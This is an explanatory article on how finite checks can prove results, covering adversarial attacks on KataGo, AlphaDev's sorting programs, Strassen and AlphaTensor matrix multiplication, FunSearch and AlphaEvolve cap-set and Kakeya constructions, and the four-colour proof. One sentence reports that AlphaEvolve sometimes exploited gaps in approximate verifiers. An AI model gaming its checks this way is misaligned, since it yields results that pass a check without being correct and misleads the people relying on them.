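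For the second defense, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a separate adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 visits. The new rings looked much like the old ones to a human and were no harder to handle.

The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small overlapping patches of the board, with a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat that too. Since the type of network was not the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

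One adversary in the same study won without a ring. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason, yet the adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. The attack was less effective when KataGo searched more.

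Later work has looked for ways to find such failures with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations a program handles badly, without training an adversary.

Some weaknesses were known without any adversary. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's training, lists large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as blind spots of superhuman Go programs. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat KataGo in two of three games in 2026. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start, so the result alone doesn't show whether KataGo misjudged a position or Shin used the head start well.

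## When a finite check is a proof: sorting programs and matrix multiplication

Every result KataGo learned from was exact, but each covered a single game. Testing a computer program usually has the same limit, because a program that passes a thousand tests can still fail on the next input. For some restricted kinds of program, however, a finite number of tests proves the program correct on every possible input. These include programs that sort a few numbers and fast methods of multiplying matrices.

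### Thirteen tests for a three-number sort

Three 32-bit integers can take 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, combinations of values, far too many to test. But if a program can only compare and copy numbers, its behavior depends only on their relative order.

In both of the inputs (2, 3, 1) and (50, 900, −7), the first number is the middle one, the second is the largest and the third is the smallest. The program's first comparison therefore has the same outcome for both inputs, and the program then copies numbers from the same positions. The same holds for every later instruction. If the program sorts 2, 3, 1 correctly, it also sorts 50, 900, −7 correctly.

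One test for each possible order is therefore enough, and three numbers have 13 orders. In six of them, all three numbers differ. In another six, exactly two are equal. There are three ways to choose the equal pair, and the pair can be lower or higher than the third number. In the last order, all three are equal.

The tests must include ties because a program that works whenever the numbers are different can still fail when some are equal. Suppose a program should put the smaller of A and B into a storage slot that holds C, but it copies A only if A is less than B, and B only if A is greater than B. If A and B are equal, it copies nothing, and C stays in the slot.

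In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used tests of this kind to train AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that searches for short sorting programs. The number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. The paper's supplement gives 75 orders for four numbers, 541 for five, 4,683 for six and 47,293 for seven.

The supplement also prints a 17-instruction program by AlphaDev that sorts three numbers, A, B and C. It makes three comparisons:

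1. It compares B and C and keeps the smaller as "low" and the larger as "high".
2. It compares A with high. The larger of these is the largest number of all, and the smaller is a provisional middle number.
3. It compares A with low. If A is less than or equal to low, A is the smallest number and low replaces the provisional middle. Otherwise low is the smallest, and the provisional middle stays.

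Here are four of the 13 cases, one of them with a tie:

| Input A, B, C | Low and high | Largest | Provisional middle | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 2 |

In the second case, the provisional middle is wrong until the third comparison replaces it with 2.

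The proof depends on what the program is allowed to do. The program must not read a slot before loading a number into it, because a leftover value could affect the result. AlphaDev's rules forbid this. The program also must not do arithmetic on the numbers. A program that compared their squares would pass all 13 tests if the tests used only 1, 2 and 3, because squaring keeps positive numbers in order. But it would place −5 after 2, because 25 is greater than 4.

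AlphaDev also worked on a task that does involve arithmetic, decoding VarInt, a format Google's software uses to store whole numbers as sequences of bytes. It found that a single addition could both test a marker bit and reset it, which normally takes two instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues checked the decoding programs on 80 inputs that covered common uses. Five bytes can hold about 1.1 trillion different values, and the argument about order doesn't extend the 80 results to the rest, so the decoder may be correct, but these tests don't prove it.

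### AlphaDev's assembly game

AlphaDev writes programs in assembly language, in which each line is one instruction to the processor. Mankowitz and colleagues set this up as a single-player game in which AlphaDev adds one instruction to the program each turn. The instruction can copy a number, compare two numbers, or copy a number only if the last comparison had a certain outcome (a conditional move).

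After each turn, the system runs the program so far on all the test inputs and compares the outputs with the correctly sorted numbers. The reward has one part for correctness and another for speed, based on either the program's length or its measured running time. As in AlphaGo, a neural network guides a search through possible continuations and learns from the completed games. The network receives the program so far and the contents of the storage slots after each test.

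AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human program. Its program for five numbers has 42 instead of 46, and its program for four matches the human record of 28.

AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers saves one instruction through what the researchers call the swap move. The human program first puts B and C in order, so that B is at most C, and then computes the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's program computes only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same answer because B is already at most C. In the program traced above, this happens in the third step, which compares low with A itself instead of with the provisional middle.

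Without the first step, the shortened part can fail. Given 3, 2, 1, it returns 2, 2, 3, losing the 1. The 13 tests run the whole program and show that the first step always prevents this failure, though someone who saw only the shortened part could reasonably call the missing comparison a bug. A similar shortcut, the copy move, saves an instruction when sorting eight numbers. There, earlier steps ensure that a fourth number, D, is at least as large as the smaller of A and C, so one part of the program can leave D out.

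The researchers also proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers under their rules. The search covered about 10³² possible programs and took more than three days, even though it skipped hopeless ones. Such a search was infeasible for four or more numbers, so the tests prove that AlphaDev's longer programs are correct but not that they are as short as possible.

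Mankowitz and colleagues also used the same verifier with a different optimizer, which makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. Starting from nothing, it failed to find the shortest known programs. Starting from a nearly optimal human program, it found programs as short as AlphaDev's for sorting three, four and five numbers. AlphaDev's advantage in these cases was not needing the human program.

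The researchers translated AlphaDev's programs for three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a widely used C++ standard library. After a review, its maintainers adopted them, the first change to these routines in over a decade. For five numbers, the researchers used a 43-instruction program because it led to more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one. The original tests covered the assembly programs, so they prove the C++ versions correct only if the translation is right. The argument about order also applies to C++ code that only compares and copies, and anyone can run the same tests on such code.

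### When zeros and ones are enough

For six numbers, running every candidate on 4,683 inputs slowed AlphaDev's training considerably. Mankowitz and colleagues looked for a smaller set of tests, starting from the zero-one principle, a theorem about sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. According to the principle, a network that correctly sorts every input of zeros and ones also sorts every other input, so checking a network for six numbers requires only 2⁶, or 64, tests.

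To see why, suppose a network fails by putting some number y before a smaller number x. Replace every number in the input that is at least y with 1, and every other number with 0. The replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so the new values end up where the old ones did. The network therefore puts a 1 before a 0, so it also fails on an input of zeros and ones.

Assembly programs don't always obey this principle, because a conditional move can copy a number that was not part of the comparison. The supplement gives a 26-instruction program that correctly sorts all 16 inputs of four zeros and ones but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. The program takes the third number as the smallest if it is less than the larger of the second and fourth. This works with zeros and ones because a number less than another must be 0, and nothing can be smaller. In the input 4, 3, 2, 1, the third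 number is 2, which is less than 3 but not the smallest.

A verifier that tested programs only on zeros and ones would accept this program, so it would be unsound. Mankowitz and colleagues restored soundness by requiring programs to follow a rule. If a comparison finds two equal numbers in a zero-one test, any conditional move that depends on it must involve only numbers equal to those two. They proved that zero-one tests are enough to verify every program that follows the rule, and a computer can check the rule during the same tests.

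The rule may exclude some correct programs, including shorter ones, but it let AlphaDev search for programs that sort up to eight numbers. AlphaDev saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices in the standard way, one takes each row of the first and each column of the second, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. Suppose the first matrix has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has the rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has the rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh). Computing it this way takes eight multiplications.

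In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- p₁ = a(f − h)
- p₂ = (a + b)h
- p₃ = (c + d)e
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₆ = (b − d)(g + h)
- p₇ = (c − a)(e + f)

The first row of the product is then (p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆, p₁ + p₂), and the second row is (p₃ + p₄, p₅ + p₁ − p₃ + p₇).

A reader can check the top-left entry by expanding its four products:

- p₅ = ae + ah + de + dh
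- p₄ = dg − de
- −p₂ = −ah − bh
- p₆ = bg + bh − dg − dh

Adding these cancels ah, de, dh, dg and bh and leaves ae + bg, as required. The letters can stand for any numbers, so this short calculation proves the formula for infinitely many matrices.

A computer checks the whole method by comparing coefficients. For 2×2 matrices, each matrix has four numbers and so does the result, which gives 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, coefficients to check. Each must be 1 if the standard formula contains that product of two letters and 0 if it does not. For 4×4 matrices, there are 16³, or 4,096, coefficients.

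Another way to check the method is to run it on every pair of matrices that each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For 2×2 matrices, there are 16 such pairs. They are enough because every p multiplies a sum of numbers from the first matrix by a sum of numbers from the second, so the results for these pairs determine the results for all others. As with sorting, the proof relies on the program's restricted form, because a program that treated large numbers differently could pass all 16 tests and still be wrong.

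Strassen's method also works when the entries of the matrices are themselves matrices, because it never changes the order of the factors. It can therefore multiply two 4×4 matrices by splitting each into four 2×2 blocks. This takes seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49 instead of the standard 64.

### AlphaTensor's game

In 2022, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, which searches for such methods by playing a different single-player game. Deza, Liu and Khalil (2023), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears*, describe how it works. The game starts with a three-dimensional array containing the coefficients of the standard formula. For 2×2 matrices, eight of the array's 64 entries are 1 and the rest are 0.

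In each move, AlphaTensor specifies one multiplication by choosing which numbers from the first matrix to combine, which from the second, and which entries of the result should include the product. The game subtracts the corresponding coefficients from the array. AlphaTensor wins when every entry of the array is zero, because its multiplications then add up to exactly the standard formula. It loses one point for each move and more for reaching the move limit, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best.

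The standard method removes one of the eight 1s per move. Strassen's p₅ changes eight entries at once, because it combines two numbers from each matrix and contributes to two entries of the result. As the first move, it removes two of the 1s but turns six zeros into −1, which later moves have to cancel. A good move can therefore leave the array looking further from zero than before, which is one reason the search is hard.

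For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, which tracks only whether a number is even or odd, so 1 + 1 = 0. A check modulo 2 proves that the method meets the specification AlphaTensor was given, but it shows only that each of the 4,096 coefficients has the right parity. A coefficient that should be 0 could be 2 in ordinary arithmetic, which would make the method wrong for ordinary numbers.

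AlphaTensor also cannot show that fewer multiplications are impossible. For 2×2 matrices, mathematicians have proved that seven is the minimum. For 3×3 matrices, Deza and colleagues report that the best known method uses 23, but the proven lower bound is only 19. They expressed the problem as a set of constraints on the coefficients and gave it to a solver that can either find a method or prove that none exists. The solver found methods with 23 multiplications but did not settle whether fewer are enough. They allowed only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, so even a proof that no shorter method exists with those coefficients would not rule out one with fractions or complex numbers.

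### From 49 to 48 for ordinary numbers

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It was one of 14 improvements to matrix multiplication methods, according to a passage from DeepMind's paper quoted in the forum discussion *New 4x4 algorithm found*. The method uses complex numbers, which include a number i whose square is −1. It also works for matrices of ordinary numbers, but it still requires complex arithmetic, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications. Going from 49 multiplications to 48 therefore didn't yet reduce the work for ordinary matrices.

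Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers. They used the fact that a matrix and its inverse cancel. If A and B are the matrices to multiply, and U, V and W are fixed matrices that have inverses, then

(UAV)(V⁻¹BW) = U(AB)W.

One can compute AB by applying the 48-multiplication method to UAV and V⁻¹BW and then undoing U and W. Because U, V and W are fixed, this changes only the coefficients in the method's sums, not the number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues first showed that such a change can introduce i into Strassen's method, which doesn't need it. They then asked whether another such change could remove i from AlphaEvolve's method.

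The method's symmetries made the search easier. Its 48 multiplications fall into two families, one of 16 and one of 32, and a group of symmetries generates each family from a single member. The researchers found a change that removed i from one member of each family and from four symmetries that generate the group, which was enough to remove it from the whole method.

The new coefficients include fractions such as 1/2 and 1/8, so the method works wherever division by 2 is possible. It doesn't work in arithmetic modulo 2, the only setting in which AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method works. Dumas and colleagues embedded the complete program in their paper's PDF, along with a command for verifying it in the algebra software Maple. The same technique removed complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, which takes 63 multiplications. *A more accurate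 rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), by the same researchers, presents a version of the 48-multiplication method with smaller rounding errors.

It is less clear that AlphaEvolve was the first to reach 48 multiplications. Epoch AI's open-problems page *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits it with the first 48-multiplication method over the complex numbers. But Dumas and colleagues point to a similar result that Igor Kaporin announced earlier, in November 2024. Kaporin searched for the coefficients numerically, by reducing the error in the equations they must satisfy. Deza and colleagues caution that numerical searches may find solutions that are accurate only to the computer's precision, and a proof needs exact coefficients.

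Dumas and colleagues cite work by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, who found that no change of the kind described above turns Kaporin's method into AlphaEvolve's, and that Kaporin's requires complex numbers. If Kaporin's method is exact, AlphaEvolve found a new method but was not the first to reach 48 multiplications.

No known method uses fewer than 48 multiplications for ordinary or complex numbers. In November 2026, Université de Lille's catalogue entry *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* still listed 48 as the best known. Epoch AI asks for a method with 47 and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum. Its checker rejects decimal numbers because rounding could hide an error. A solver must write each coefficient as an exact fraction or in terms of a root of a stated polynomial. For instance, a solver who needs the square root of 2 can specify a number t with t² − 2 = 0 and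 calculate with t exactly.

AI has also produced new results on multiplying very large matrices. The number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows roughly as a power of n, and mathematicians had long conjectured that the smallest possible exponent was 2. OpenAI found a method with exponent 9/4, which Shpilka (2026) set out in October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November, OpenAI released a 111-page argument that no method has a lower exponent. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the argument came with only a partial machine-checked proof.

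Even if the whole argument is correct, it doesn't settle whether 47 multiplications are possible for 4×4 matrices. Applying a 4×4 method with R multiplications to ever larger blocks gives an exponent of log₄ R, which is about 2.79 for R = 48. If the exponent can't be lower than 9/4, R must be at least 4^(9/4), or about 22.6, which is well below 47.

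## Constructions that prove themselves: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications proves that 48 are enough, but not that 47 are too few. Every witness, an explicit object whose properties anyone can check, has this limit.

When the question is how large or small something can be, a witness therefore gives a bound on one side only. An example with 512 points proves that the largest possible set has at least 512 points or, if the question is about the smallest possible set, that the smallest has at most 512. The other bound has to hold for every possible set, including those nobody has thought of.

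Google DeepMind has built two systems that search for witnesses with language models: FunSearch in 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve in 2025.

### Cap sets

The nine points (x, y) whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2 form a grid. Addition is modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a set of these points in which no three different points add up to zero in every coordinate. Three different points add up to zero exactly when they lie on a line, if a line that leaves the grid on one side reenters on the other. The definition is the same for points with more coordinates, and the number of coordinates is the dimension.

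The points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set. There are four ways to choose three of them:

- (0, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)
- (0, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 2)
- (0, 0) + (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1)
- (0, 1) + (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 2)

No sum is (0, 0), so a cap set in two dimensions can have at least four points.

Ruling out five points requires an argument that covers every set of five. The three points in any row of the grid add up to zero, so a cap set has at most two points in each row. Five points would therefore have to be split two, two and one among the three rows. Besides its own row, three lines pass through the lone point, and the other four points must all lie on those three lines. At least two of them therefore share a line with the lone point. Those three points add up to zero, so the set is not a cap set, and the maximum is four.

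Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 has 3⁸, or 6,561, points. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper that introduced FunSearch, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues put the number of possibilities in dimension 8 at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, which has 764 digits.

Checking a given set is still easy. For any two different points, exactly one other point brings the sum to zero. For (0, 0) and (0, 1), it is (0, 2). A program can calculate this third point for every pair and look it up in the set. If none of the third points is in the set, the set is a cap set. A set of 512 points has 512 × 511 / 2, or 130,816, pairs. Testing all triples would give the same answer but take more than 22 million checks.

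### How FunSearch builds a cap set

A FunSearch user writes a program called the skeleton and leaves one function in it for a language model to rewrite. For cap sets, this is the priority function, which gives every point a number. Each round has four steps:

1. The priority function scores all the points. The first version gives every point a score of 0.
2. The skeleton goes through the points from the highest score to the lowest. It adds each point to the set unless the point would complete a line with two points already there.
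3. The evaluator checks the finished set and returns its size. FunSearch discards programs that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
4. FunSearch picks two stored programs, favoring short ones with high scores, and shows them to the language model in order of score. The model writes the next version of the priority function.

The skeleton never adds a point that would complete a line, so a bad priority function produces a cap set that is small but still valid.

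If all points have the same priority and the skeleton takes them in counting order, it keeps exactly the points that contain only 0s and 1s. Any point with a 2 completes a line with two earlier points, as (0, 2, 1) does with (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In dimension 8, this gives 2⁸ = 256 points, so FunSearch had to find an order that does better.

FunSearch divides its programs into separate groups to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. It regularly empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving group. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from Codey, a fast language model for writing code, which they did not train on the problem.

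FunSearch matched the size of the largest known cap sets in dimensions 3 to 7. In dimension 8, it found one with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The old record came from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets, but FunSearch found its set without being given a way to combine them.

### Why FunSearch searches for programs

FunSearch searched for programs that generate sets of points. It could have searched for the sets directly, and a list of 512 points would have proved the same bound. But a small change to a program can rearrange the whole set, and a short program can describe a very large object if the object has some structure. One object in the study has more than 200,000 vectors, and the program that generates it has only a few lines. This approach would have failed if good cap sets had no short description, and according to a first-hand account in *AI Finds A Way*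 (2026), it was not clear beforehand that they had one.

People can also read a program. The one for the 512-point set compares entries in mirrored positions, such as the second and the last. From this, the researchers worked out by hand how to build the set from four groups of 128 points. Of the 256 points with no zero coordinate, the first group contains those in which at least two of three mirrored pairs match. Each pair is as likely to match as not, so exactly half of the points, 128, qualify.

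Readable programs aren't necessarily general. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which describes other experiments with FunSearch, reports that programs evolved on fixed instances of a problem tend not to work well on other instances. FunSearch has also evolved rules for packing items into bins, but there the score is an average over test cases, so it doesn't prove a result the way an explicit construction does.

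### From one cap set to a growth rate

Attaching every point of one cap set to every point of another gives a larger cap set. If three of the combined points add up to zero, so do their first parts and their second parts. The three first parts must then be equal, and so must the three second parts, so the three points are the same. A cap set with 4 points in dimension 2 therefore gives one with 16 points in dimension 4, 64 in dimension 6 and so on.

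A single cap set therefore gives a bound for all high dimensions. Mathematicians express this bound as a growth rate, the factor by which the largest cap set grows per dimension in the long run. A cap set with N points in dimension n proves that the rate is at least N^(1/n). The set with 512 points gives only 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is less than the 2.196 from the known set with 112 points in dimension 6, so FunSearch's record in dimension 8 did not improve the bound.

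A separate FunSearch experiment did, by searching for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets more efficiently. An admissible set consists of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. The vectors all have the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have their nonzero entries in the same positions. For any three vectors, there must also be a coordinate in which their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order.

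The mathematician Fred Tyrrell had used such a set to prove a growth rate of at least 2.2180. FunSearch first found one with 792 vectors, which raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read its program, they noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group leaves the set unchanged. They then had FunSearch search only for sets with this kind of symmetry. The smaller search space let it handle longer vectors, and it found a set of 237,984 vectors with 24 coordinates each, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

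The increase in the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 was the largest in 20 years. It is about 0.1 percent per dimension, so the guaranteed cap set in dimension 1,000 is roughly 2.7 times as large. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that the bound is still far from the proven upper limit of 2.756.

### Later cap-set records

*X-evolve* (2025), which also guides an evolutionary search with a language model, found an admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors and raised the growth rate to 2.2203.

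Any such record that relies on combining copies of one cap set can be beaten. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that for any cap set, some higher dimension contains a larger cap set than combining copies gives. From a cap set with N points in dimension n, they build one with r × N^(2r−2) points in dimension 2nr, for any whole number r. Copies alone give N^(2r) points in that dimension, so the new set is larger once r exceeds N².

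With the four-point example, r = 17 is enough. In dimension 68, copies of the example give 4³⁴ points, or 16 × 4³², while the new set has 17 × 4³². For realistic records, the gain is tiny. Hametner and Tyrrell calculate that their method would change 2.2203 only in the 452nd decimal place.

Much larger gains followed in the fall of 2026. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) reports that the mathematician Eric Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175 in September, and then proves a bound of 2.2292. Lu's construction starts with FunSearch's 512-point set. Deleting one coordinate makes some of the points coincide, and 160 of the remaining points each come from two of the original ones. Starting from these 160 points, Lu builds the two alphabets used to assemble cap sets in very high dimensions. The proof combines a general argument with a finite computation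 in whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors.

FunSearch's set reappears in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026). Holden started from a 236-point cap set known since 1994 and constructed one with 1,104 points in dimension 9, where the previous record was 1,082. The new set has three layers of 512, 80 and 512 points. Both outer layers are FunSearch's set in different coordinates, so the structure of FunSearch's set now follows from older mathematics. Holden, who used OpenAI's Codex for exploration and coding, also raised the record in dimension 11 from 5,504 to 5,744. Both new sets come with a written proof and a check of all pairs of points, about 16.5 million pairs for the larger set.

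In dimension 8, Holden's table still lists 512 as the best known size, but nobody has shown that it is the maximum. For dimension 11, *The Endless Exam* (2026) gives a proven upper bound of 16,857, nearly three times the size of Holden's set.

### AlphaEvolve's two modes

FunSearch evolves one function of up to about 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines, test each candidate for hours and work with thousands of language model samples instead of millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes two ways of using AlphaEvolve.

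In search mode, each evolved program is a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Its score is the quality of the best object it produces. Calling a language model takes far more computation than checking one candidate, so it helps that a single call can produce a program that searches through millions of candidates. Early in a run, programs that explore broadly may do best, and later ones may specialize in small refinements. The chain of programs can be hard to interpret, but a verifier needs only the final object.

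In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve looks for a program that constructs a good object for every size n. The evaluator tests the program on a range of sizes, in the hope that the program captures a pattern that holds beyond that range. Showing AlphaEvolve fewer earlier solutions, and only for small n, led to programs that generalized better.

Search mode outputs a witness. A program from generalizer mode produces a witness for each size at which someone runs it and checks the output, but the claim that it works for all sizes needs a separate proof.

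### Results on 67 problems

In the same study, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known results on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. The researchers think experts could have achieved some of the improvements with conventional methods, and they credit the best results to combining AlphaEvolve with human expertise.

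AlphaEvolve produces examples, so for many of the problems it could work on only one of the two bounds. One problem asks for the largest constant C for which a certain inequality holds for every non-negative function. A function that violates the inequality for some value of C proves that the constant is smaller than that value. One simple function gives an upper bound of π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the exact answer. By the time of the study, they had proved that the constant lies between 1.28 and 1.50992. AlphaEvolve found functions that lowered the upper bound, with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model.

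Some verifiers were only approximate. For example, some tested whether a function was positive by checking it at sample points. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the gaps in these verifiers.

AlphaEvolve could fall short simply because it lacked a hint. The researchers asked it for small Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually found sets that left out the full number.

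Another search failed although a better object existed. The goal was to find a set of large area in a unit square whose opposite edges are joined. For any finite selection of points from the set, it must be possible to remove the points one at a time without ever removing one midway between two that remain. Sets with larger areas give better bounds for a relative of the cap set problem. Wagner reported in November 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found many sets with an area of about 7/24, or 0.2917, which matched the record, but none larger.

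A year later, in *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds*, Elsholtz and Roth (2026) constructed a set with an area of about 0.2943 and proved that no such set can have an area above 0.4.

### Kakeya sets and the limits of checking examples

A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find the smallest one. On the grid of nine points, lines have four directions, with three parallel lines in each. Removing any two points leaves a Kakeya set, because two points can interrupt at most two of the three parallel lines in each direction. Removing any three points does not, because in some direction they lie on three different parallel lines and interrupt all of them. If the three points are on one line, this happens in every other direction. If they are not, the lines joining them have three different directions, and it happens in the fourth. The smallest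 Kakeya set on this grid therefore has seven points.

On larger grids, the coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and arithmetic is modulo p. Georgiev and his coauthors wanted constructions that work for infinitely many primes, so they used generalizer mode. They scored each program by the average size of its sets, relative to the grid, across many large primes.

For any one prime, a computer can list the points of a set and look for a line in each direction. That check is exact, but no finite number of such checks covers all primes, and a pattern that holds in many cases can still fail. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

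In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points in the grid, and counting the points of the construction directly also gives 53. To get from such agreements to a theorem, the researchers used two more Google systems:

1. Deep Think, a reasoning system based on a language model, studied AlphaEvolve's program and derived a formula for the size of its sets, with a proof.
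2. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. A match gave them some confidence in the proof but did not settle it.
3. AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The Lean proof replaced the checks of individual primes with one that covers all the primes in question. AlphaProof could produce the proof because the argument was long but elementary, and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything the argument needed.

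In four dimensions, the same process broke down after the first step. Deep Think found that the size of AlphaEvolve's construction depends on elliptic curves, a type of cubic curve. This makes the size irregular, so the proof gives only an approximate formula:

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16, with an error of at most a constant times p^(3/2).

The researchers could not test this formula against the actual sizes, as they had in three dimensions. Its constant was unspecified, so a difference at any particular prime would not have contradicted it. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand, and they did the same for a construction in five dimensions.

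The three results differ in what a reader has to trust. A program checked the proof in dimension 3, but the claims in dimensions 4 and 5 depend on mathematicians having caught every error in long arguments written by a language model. AlphaEvolve's exact scores for individual primes don't much reduce the risk of a missed error, because the general argument could be wrong even if every tested case is correct.

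The gains were also small. In each of the three dimensions, the two largest terms of the formula match those of an earlier construction by mathematicians, so any improvement is in the smaller terms. After a simple change of coordinates, the four-dimensional set differs from the earlier one only within a three-dimensional part of the grid. AlphaEvolve had not been given the earlier paper.

For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analyzing. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument. Their construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record, and Tao wrote up the proof in a separate paper.

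## Proofs found by computer search, from the Robbins conjecture to SAT certificates

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve find witnesses, which can refute a claim that something does not exist but can't prove one. A computer can prove such a claim by deducing it from axioms or by dividing all the candidates into a finite number of cases and ruling out each case.

### The four-color theorem

According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions have different colors. There are infinitely many maps, so a computer can't try them all. Mathematicians instead suppose that some map needs five colors, take the smallest such map and derive a contradiction.

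Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, explains how the proof of the four-color theorem works for maps in which exactly three regions meet at every corner. The average region in such a map has 6 − 12/F sides, where F is the number of regions, so some region has at most five. Suppose the smallest map that needs five colors has a region with three sides. Erasing one of those sides gives a smaller map, which needs only four colors. When the side is restored, the triangle's neighbors use at most three of them, which leaves one for the triangle. The smallest map that needs five colors therefore can't contain a triangle.

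Mathematicians call a pattern reducible if it can't occur in a smallest counterexample. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published an argument that five-sided regions are reducible too, but it contained a mistake that took ten years to spot and almost a century to fix. The correct proof replaces the five-sided region with a list of larger groups of regions. It has to show that every group on the list is reducible and that any smallest counterexample would contain at least one of them.

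Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed such a proof in 1976. Their list had 1,834 groups, according to *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026), and a computer program checked each one. A revised proof from 1995 needed only 633 groups, but the computer had to check about 20 million cases for each of 137 of them.

Readers could check the written part of these proofs but not the code. Gonthier points out that running a program several times is weak evidence, because a programmer's mistake affects every run. In 2000, he set out to prove part of the 1995 code correct with Coq, a proof assistant. He succeeded, but this left open whether the statement of correctness was itself right. Settling that meant formalizing the entire theorem, which took until 2005.

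Gonthier proved that whenever a certain program returns "true" for a group of regions, that group is reducible. Coq then ran the program on every group, so the formal proof doesn't write out the 20 million cases. The theorem is no longer in doubt, but Cook notes that there is still no human-readable proof that shows why four colors are enough.

### The Robbins conjecture

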